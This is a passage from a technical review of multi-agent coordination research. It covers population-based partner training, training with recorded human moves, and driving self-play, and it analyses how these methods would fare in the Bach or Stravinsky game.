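All three methods improved up to eight partners and got worse at 15. The spread between the four training runs was often above one point, so the peak may not be exactly at eight, but a larger population clearly did not keep helping. In two-player Hanabi, ScaPT scored 15.95 with these outsiders and Other-Play 13.48. Hui and colleagues also tested Off-Belief Learning, which scored 23.80 between its own seeds and only 3.80 with the outsiders. This is an extreme case of cross-play scores within a single method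 failing to predict performance with outsiders.

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, use a language model to create the partners. The model writes short descriptions of how a player might behave, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. A second model checks recordings of each program's play against its description, and the first model revises the code until they match. An agent then trains with these programs as partners. Teiletche and colleagues tested the agent in four common-reward games, with hand-written partners that none of the methods had used in training. The table gives each agent's lowest team score with any of these partners.

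| Training method | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners written by a language model | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |

In the rendezvous game, two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks, so it is close to the pure coordination problem. Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with its worst partner, probably because the seeds did not cover all four landmarks. CoMeDi did as well as the new method. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues found that almost all of the Fictitious Co-Play partners fetched onions, so the agent trained with them never learned to fetch onions.

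They also varied the number of distinct programs in Overcooked while keeping the amount of training fixed. The agent failed completely with at least one test partner when there were one or two programs, but not when there were three or more. The variety of the population stopped growing after four. The Overcooked advantage in the table is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was 44.6, larger than the average. The test partners were scripts with narrow habits, and no people took part. People did well with Fictitious Co-Play agents in the earlier study, probably in part because a person can adjust to an agent that does not fetch onions.

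Writing partner programs from descriptions would suit Bach or Stravinsky. The check on each program compares its behaviour with its description and does not use rewards, so the players' conflict of interest would not affect the check. A language model could easily describe a player who insists, one who gives way and one who takes turns. In the 20-round example, two partners were enough because they were well chosen.

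### When two best responses meet

A conflict of interest matters more in the second stage. The closest experiment in a game where players have different tastes is probably Köster and colleagues' test of whether berry growers would adapt when the other players changed, but all 12 networks were still learning at the same time. Melting Pot's exploiters train against fixed bots, but on one scenario at a time, so they never have to tell conventions apart.

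Suppose one developer trains a Bach fan on the even mixture of fixed partners, and another trains a Stravinsky fan on the same mixture. Each agent averages 49 in training. When the two play each other, the Bach fan opens with Bach and the Stravinsky fan with Stravinsky. Each then copies the other's previous move, so they never match and both score 0.

If every match gave both players 2.5 instead, neither option would be the better opening. Agents that opened differently would still miss in every round, but agents that opened alike, including any two copies of one agent, would always match. The conflict prevents this because it gives each agent a reason to open with its own favourite. Under the rule that favours difficult partners, each would open with the other's favourite, and they would also miss in every round.

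Adding partners who adapt does not solve the problem by itself. A fixed population always has at least one deterministic best response, which makes the same choice whenever the history is the same. If the two developers use mirror-image populations and obtain mirror-image deterministic policies, then in every round both agents insist or both give way, so they never match, whatever the populations contain. In practice, small differences between the training runs could make one agent hold out longer than the other, so that one gives way while the other insists. Without such a difference, one of the agents has to act at random for them to match, and training against frozen partners gives it no reason to.

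## Working out which convention a partner follows

Training with a varied population gives an agent practice with many conventions, but it still has to find out which one a new partner follows. Developers can collect evidence about the partner before training, or train the agent to find out during play. In most of the experiments below, the players have no reason to disagree about the convention. Driving is a partial exception, since two cars at a junction may both want to go first. The calculations for Bach or Stravinsky are inferences from the published methods, not published results.

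### Training with a few recorded moves

Lerer and Peysakhovich consider an agent that will join a group with an established convention, such as a self-driving car entering a country's traffic. The developer has a simulator and a few recorded moves by members of the group. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, simulates the whole group and trains all its members together. Each simulated player i maximises

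J_i + λ · Σ log π_i(a | s),

where J_i is the player's expected reward, the sum covers the situations s and moves a recorded for that player, and π_i(a | s) is the probability that its policy makes the recorded move. The logarithm is 0 when the policy is certain to make that move and falls steeply as the probability shrinks, so the second term pulls training towards policies that fit the records. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. Without the second term, the method is ordinary self-play. Without the first, it is behavioural cloning, which only imitates.

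The records are too few for an agent to learn to play from them, but they can be enough to identify the convention if, as Lerer and Peysakhovich assume, the group is already playing some equilibrium. The agent learns to play through self-play, and the records only have to steer it towards one of the few equilibria it might otherwise reach by chance.

However, the second term can distort the game. In one of their examples, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that chooses the same. If the training forces one agent to choose A, a new stable outcome appears in which the other four choose B. Shrinking λ towards 0 during training prevents this, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in their experiments.

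Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a theorem for a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to their best response and the developer uses the records only to set the starting policies. The theorem applies to games they call Markov strategic complements, where one player's best response never moves further from a convention when the other's policy moves closer to it. If best responses also always converge, using the records never removes a starting point from which learning reaches the group's convention. In at least one situation, recording the group's move adds such starting points, though the theorem does not give their number.

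Bach or Stravinsky meets the condition even though the players prefer different outcomes, because each player's best response is to match the other's choice. One recorded round showing both players' moves would start them both at the group's convention, where they would stay.

The effect is similar under gradient ascent. Suppose the developer has one recorded round, in which both players chose Stravinsky. With p and q again the probabilities that the Bach fan and the Stravinsky fan choose Bach, the earlier equations become

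p′ = 5q − 2 − λ/(1 − p) and q′ = 5p − 3 − λ/(1 − q).

With λ = 1, players who start anywhere inside the square end up at Stravinsky. With λ = 0.1, the starting point can still outweigh the record. For example, two players who both start at 0.9 settle near Bach, at about 0.96 and 0.94.

### Traffic, language and hunting

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three games. The first was the traffic game described earlier, in which agents learn to drive on the left in some training runs and on the right in others. Each of the ten agents earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. They trained an agent with the new method and placed it among nine agents that had already settled on a side. Twenty recorded moves, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to get it to drive on the same side as the others. Behavioural cloning with the same records did not produce a competent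 driver.

In the language game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. A language assigns a different symbol to each landmark, so there are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages, and agents from separately trained pairs did poorly together. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, which must also learn to navigate. The combined method earned high rewards in both roles with fairly few records.

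The third game was a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent earned 1 for stepping on a plant, and both agents earned 5 if they stepped on the stag at the same moment. Early in training a partner rarely reaches the stag in time, so agents learn to gather plants instead. None of the pairs trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt, so Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a hunting partner for the test with different rewards, giving nothing for plants and 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone. An agent trained with a moderate number of that partner's recorded moves often learned to hunt and did almost as well with that partner as two hunters trained together did with each other.

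A few records of real behaviour can therefore supply a convention that is missing from a population made by self-play.

None of the three games has players who prefer different conventions, and Lerer and Peysakhovich leave partly misaligned incentives to future work. The conflict should make little difference when a Bach fan joins a large group that plays Stravinsky, because following the group is still the fan's best response.

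Coordination is harder when two strangers both adapt, because the method assumes that only one side does. Suppose the Bach fan's developer has records of the Stravinsky fan choosing Stravinsky, and the Stravinsky fan's developer has records of the Bach fan choosing Bach. If both train their agents on these records, each agent learns to give way, and they fail to coordinate. This could also happen in a common-reward game. A conflict of interest gives developers an additional reason to manipulate the records, since a developer who expects others to train on its agent's past moves gains if those moves show the agent insisting on its preferred option.

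Turn-taking is also hard to detect from records of single moves. If a partner chose Bach ten times and Stravinsky ten times but the order wasn't recorded, the partner could have been taking turns or tossing a coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich use policies that depend only on the current situation, although they note that their approach could extend to whole sequences.

### Human driving data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, apply a similar idea to simulated cars. They train a network to imitate a small amount of human driving, then freeze it. New agents learn by self-play, earning 1 for reaching their destination and losing 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with a further penalty when their choices differ from the frozen network's. This penalty applies in every situation the agents reach, whereas Lerer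 and Peysakhovich's extra term applies only in the recorded situations.

To test the agents, Cornelisse and colleagues put one trained car among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys. The table shows how often something went wrong.

| Human driving used in training | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
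| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data reduced the car's at-fault collisions by about two thirds, and more data made little further difference. An agent trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of cases. However, cars trained with the data left the road about twice as often as cars trained without it, and ten minutes of data increased total collisions.

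Cornelisse and colleagues describe driving as a mixed-motive game because drivers want to reach their own destinations but must coordinate to do so. In one of their examples, a car trained without human data squeezes through narrow gaps, while one trained with human data waits for others to pass. The other vehicles in this test are replayed from recordings and never react or give way, so waiting is a safe habit. The test therefore cannot show what happens when two cars each wait for the other, or when both go.

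Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, paired agents from separate training runs. Their agents start as a network that imitates human driving in one city, then adapt to another city by self-play on that city's map, with a penalty for moving away from the starting network. For each of three pairs of cities, they trained agents from five random seeds and paired them in all 25 ways.

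Agents succeeded about as often in cross-play as in self-play, and the two rates never differed by more than about half a percentage point across all three pairs of cities. In the transfer from Boston to Singapore, success rates for 19 saved versions of the agents ranged from 87.3% to 94.3% in self-play and from 87.2% to 94.3% in cross-play.

This is very different from Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, where agents from runs that had settled on opposite sides did badly together. Wang and colleagues credit the shared human-like starting point and the penalty, which limit how far the seeds can diverge. The map probably helped too, since it includes the direction of traffic and the agents do not have to choose a side themselves. An agent trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car, but after adaptation to the Boston map, all the cars in the same scene kept right.

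Most of the remaining failures also had little to do with other cars. In Singapore, the adapted agents failed in 7.7% of episodes. Only 0.7% of episodes ended in a failure with a collision, while in 6.5% the car ran out of time. Clashes of conventions could therefore have been rare in any case. Wang and colleagues also trained agents from scratch on the Singapore map without human data. These agents reached about 99% success but drove less like people. Pairing different seeds of them would show whether the map alone was enough to make agents compatible, but the cross-play test covers only agents with the human starting point.

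The adapted agents did worse among vehicles replaying recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to merge in ways that rely on others responding, which replayed vehicles cannot do. Agents trained by one method with different seeds can therefore share a habit that the rest of the traffic lacks. This concern motivates *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, and it would apply to two companies that start from networks trained on different drivers.

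A shared starting network would also close the gap between self-play and cross-play in Bach or Stravinsky. If the network had learned from players who always meet at Bach, and the penalty were strong enough, every seed would choose Bach and cross-play would average 2.5, the same as self-play. But the player who prefers Stravinsky would get 2 every time, so its developer would have reason to want a different network. Drivers have less reason to object to a shared convention, because the car that yields at one junction often has priority at the next.

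### Two agents that copy each other

Without records, an agent has to learn the partner's convention from the partner's moves. The simplest rule is to copy the partner's last move. This works with a partner that always makes the same choice, but it fails with another agent that copies.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan** | Bach | Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
| **Stravinsky fan** | Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky | Bach |

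Each agent gives way to the choice that its partner is about to abandon, so the two swap options for ever and earn nothing.

A little randomness solves the problem. Suppose that after a mismatch the Bach fan switches with probability c and the Stravinsky fan with probability d. They match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability

c(1 − d) + d(1 − c).

The probability of matching on the next round is 0 when both agents always switch. If c = 1/2, it is 1/2 whatever d is, so an agent that switches half the time misses one more round on average with any partner of this kind, including one that never switches. Once the agents match, copying the partner's last action is the same as repeating one's own, so they stay matched.

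In a common-reward game, both developers could adopt this rule and neither would gain by changing it. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players' conflicting preferences undermine it. If each agent opens with its own favourite, and after a mismatch the Stravinsky fan switches with probability 1/2 and the Bach fan with probability c, the two match equally quickly whatever c is. But they end up at Bach with probability 1/(1 + 2c), which falls from 1 when c = 0 to 1/3 when c = 1. The Bach fan therefore does best by never switching. If the Stravinsky fan's developer reasons the same way, both agents keep playing their own favourites and never match.

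### Partners that can follow only some conventions

An agent trained only with fixed partners learns to follow them, and it has no practice with a partner that would follow its lead. *ConventionPlay* describes a training method of the same name that adds such partners. It has five steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents by self-play with different seeds, and pair them all with one another.
2. Group the agents by their cross-play scores. Agents that do well and badly with the same partners belong together, and each group counts as one convention.
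3. Rebalance the groups, by first drawing a convention at random and then an agent that follows it.
4. Train adaptive partners, each as a best response to agents from some of the groups but not all of them.
5. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

The researchers compare two ways of forming the groups. One is spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by similarity. The other approximates the cross-play matrix X by ZWZᵀ, where Z records how strongly each agent belongs to each convention and W records what two followers of the same convention earn together. Both require the number of conventions to be specified in advance. The second also assumes that any two followers of a convention are compatible, which can fail when the players must take different roles.

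They tested rebalancing by itself in a matrix game with four equally good conventions. The conventions contained one, one, two and six of the available actions, so some were easier to find than others, and self-play mostly found the largest. An agent trained on the rebalanced population earned up to 40% more with test partners spread evenly over the four. A developer who knows each partner's convention can rebalance a skewed population, and the grouping step identifies those conventions.

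The experiments tested the full method on three common-reward games. In the first, two agents choose among eight options for 20 rounds and see only their partner's last three moves. In the rendezvous game, they meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five methods, passing it back and forth and changing tools. Each game has a version in which every convention has a different value and both players agree on which is best.

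The table shows scores from that version, as a percentage of the highest reward in each game. The first number is the score of the agent trained with ConventionPlay, using spectral clustering. The number in brackets is the score of the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which trained only with fixed partners.

| Test partners | Matrix game | Rendezvous | Task-Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed to one convention | 36.6 (37.4) | 60.6 (56.5) | 44.7 (38.9) |
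| Trained to follow some conventions | 52.6 (24.0) | 66.1 (53.7) | 53.7 (14.5) |
| Hand-written, able to switch | 17.2 (14.9) | 36.6 (27.9) | 58.6 (24.8) |

In the matrix game, the ConventionPlay and Fictitious Co-Play agents did about equally well with fixed partners, but the ConventionPlay agent earned more than twice as much with the trained adaptive ones. Two other methods did better than Fictitious Co-Play with the adaptive partners. A version of CoMeDi scored 48.1 and maximum-entropy training scored 46.3, but both scored only about 30 with fixed partners, so no rival to ConventionPlay did well with both kinds.

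The hand-written partners in the matrix game show a limit of the method. Each plays a default option until it sees the agent choose one particular alternative, then switches to that alternative permanently. To find it, the agent must try options that do not match the partner's. The ConventionPlay agent got 51% of the possible reward with these partners, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent got 49%. With the trained adaptive partners, the two agents got 81% and 39%, respectively.

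The ConventionPlay agent does better with adaptive partners because it probes. When a fixed partner kept choosing the least valuable option, most of the other agents matched it within one to three moves, while the ConventionPlay agent first tried other options for three to six moves in case the partner could do better. Those moves are wasted on a partner that never changes. With partners that adapted for a limited number of moves and then committed, the ConventionPlay agent did slightly worse than the leading alternatives when the partners committed early, but it gained an advantage that grew as they stayed flexible for longer.

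The method also helps when no convention is better than another, although the paper describes the agents as roughly equal in that case. In the matrix game with equal payoffs, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 95.2 with fixed partners but 65.9 with trained adaptive ones, while the ConventionPlay agent scored 85.5 with the adaptive partners. Since there was no better convention to steer towards, the drop probably happened because two agents that both try to follow get in each other's way, as the two copiers do. The paper identifies a similar deadlock in Task-Relay, where each agent repeats noncommittal moves while waiting for the other to choose.

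No test paired two agents trained by the full method. If two such agents met in a game where both preferred the same convention, they could both lead towards it and match.

### Classifying the partner

ConventionPlay leaves one network to recognise the partner and respond to it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, separate the two jobs. They too group a population by cross-play, using a measure of how similar two trained pairs A and B are:

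The ratio for pairs A and B is the combined score of the two mixed pairs (A's first player with B's second, and B's first player with A's second) divided by the combined score of pair A and pair B.

If scores in Bach or Stravinsky add the two players' payoffs, this measure is 1 for two pairs that always meet at Bach, 0 for a Bach pair and a Stravinsky pair, and 0.5 for a Bach pair and a pair that takes turns. It would therefore sort the conventions correctly even though the players disagree about which is best.

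Ni and colleagues then train a separate best response for each group. They also train one network on each group, and another on all the groups, to predict the partner's next task, such as picking up an onion. During play, the agent uses the response trained for the group whose network's predictions have best matched the general network's so far in the episode. It chooses again at every step. At the start it has no evidence, so it picks a response at random.

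A small signalling game shows why separate responses can help. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters, so there are 24 codes that give each number its own letter. Bob sees the letter and guesses the number. They gain 1 for a correct guess and lose 1 for a wrong one, and either can opt out for 0. Bob learns the number after each of the 16 rounds, so he can work out Alice's code as they play. As the population of Alices grew, a single best response increasingly played the same way with everyone, while the method that selects among responses kept adapting.

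In Overcooked, the method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. When Ni and colleagues increased the training population from 5 to 75 partners in the hardest kitchen, both methods improved, but the selecting agent improved more. Both were tested only with new agents, not people. These agents were made by the same procedure as the training population, which favours any method that sorts partners into groups learned in training.

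Probing a partner reveals more than watching it. Suppose a Bach fan switches to Stravinsky in the second round, and its partner chooses Stravinsky from then on. The partner might insist on Stravinsky or might be copying the Bach fan, and the Bach fan can't tell which until it tries Bach again. Training with fixed partners doesn't reward a classifier for running this test, and in Overcooked the classifier loses nothing by accepting a plan that is as good as any other.

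Ni and colleagues found that their agent did better using the whole episode than only recent moves, but they note that a short memory would be more useful with a partner that changes its strategy. The effect of memory when two adaptive agents meet can be seen in a simplified version for matrix games, where each agent chooses the option its partner has chosen most often and tosses a coin if there is a tie. If they mismatch in the first round, both switch and miss again. Each has now seen both options once, so both toss a coin, and they match half the time. They stay matched once they match, and otherwise repeat the process. After a first-round mismatch, they lose four rounds on average, including the first.

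When two agents prefer different options, an agent that has seen each option equally often no longer chooses at random, because with payoffs of 3 and 2 it does better by choosing its own favourite. The two agents' histories are then always mirror images, so in each round they either both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's, and they never match.

### When each agent steers towards its own favourite

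In the games used to test ConventionPlay, an agent that leads its partner to a better convention benefits both of them. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players prefer different conventions, so an agent can steer its partner to get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. No source tests the method in such a game, but one can work out what it would teach an agent.

Suppose a Bach fan trains for 20-round games with three equally common partners. One always plays Bach, one always plays Stravinsky, and one is a Stravinsky fan that opens with Stravinsky and then copies the Bach fan's previous choice. The Bach fan's best opening is Bach. If the partner opens with Stravinsky, it is either fixed or a copier. The Bach fan can find out which by choosing Bach again, because a copier will play Bach in the second round and a fixed partner will play Stravinsky. With a fixed partner, this loses 2 points. With a copier, it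 earns the Bach fan 57 points over the remaining rounds, compared with at most 51 if the Bach fan gives way first and returns to Bach later. Choosing Bach again is better if more than a quarter of the partners that open with Stravinsky are copiers, and here half of them are.

The trained agent would therefore choose Bach for two rounds and switch to Stravinsky in the third if its partner had not switched to Bach. A Stravinsky fan trained on the mirror-image population would do the same with the composers swapped. The table shows the total payoffs when every agent opens with its own favourite, with the Bach fan's payoff listed first.

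| | Stravinsky fan insists | Stravinsky fan copies | Stravinsky fan probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan insists** | 0, 0 | 57, 38 | 54, 36 |
| **Bach fan copies** | 38, 57 | 0, 0 | 38, 57 |
| **Bach fan probes** | 36, 54 | 57, 38 | 0, 0 |

Two players that use the same rule earn nothing together. Two probers both hold out for two rounds, conclude that the other is fixed, and give way together in the third. Their zero is calculated as if both then keep the option they switched to, but they would also earn nothing if each copied the other's last move from then on. Neither has met a partner in training that insisted twice and then yielded, so it is hard to predict what the networks would do from the fourth round on.

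If both players received 3 for matching on Bach and 2 for matching on Stravinsky, two probing agents would both open with Bach and match at once. The stand-off arises because the agents prefer different outcomes, so each starts by testing a different one.

More levels of training would probably prolong the miscoordination. One rival method in the ConventionPlay experiments trains agents in five levels, each learning to respond to the levels below. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that trained with probers would find that they give way in the third round, so it would learn to insist for three rounds. The next level would learn to insist for four. Each level would do well against the ones below it, but two agents from the same level would fail to coordinate for longer than two from the level before.

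Probing also depends on the partner revealing what it can do. In a common-reward game, a partner that can follow a better convention gains by responding to the probe. But in Bach or Stravinsky, a Stravinsky fan in the table scores 38 points for following a Bach fan that probes and 54 for ignoring it. A developer whose agent could follow both conventions would do better if the agent seemed able to follow only one. Stastny and colleagues describe this incentive for rigidity. If many developers acted on it, a partner's refusal to switch conventions would no longer show that it was unable to.
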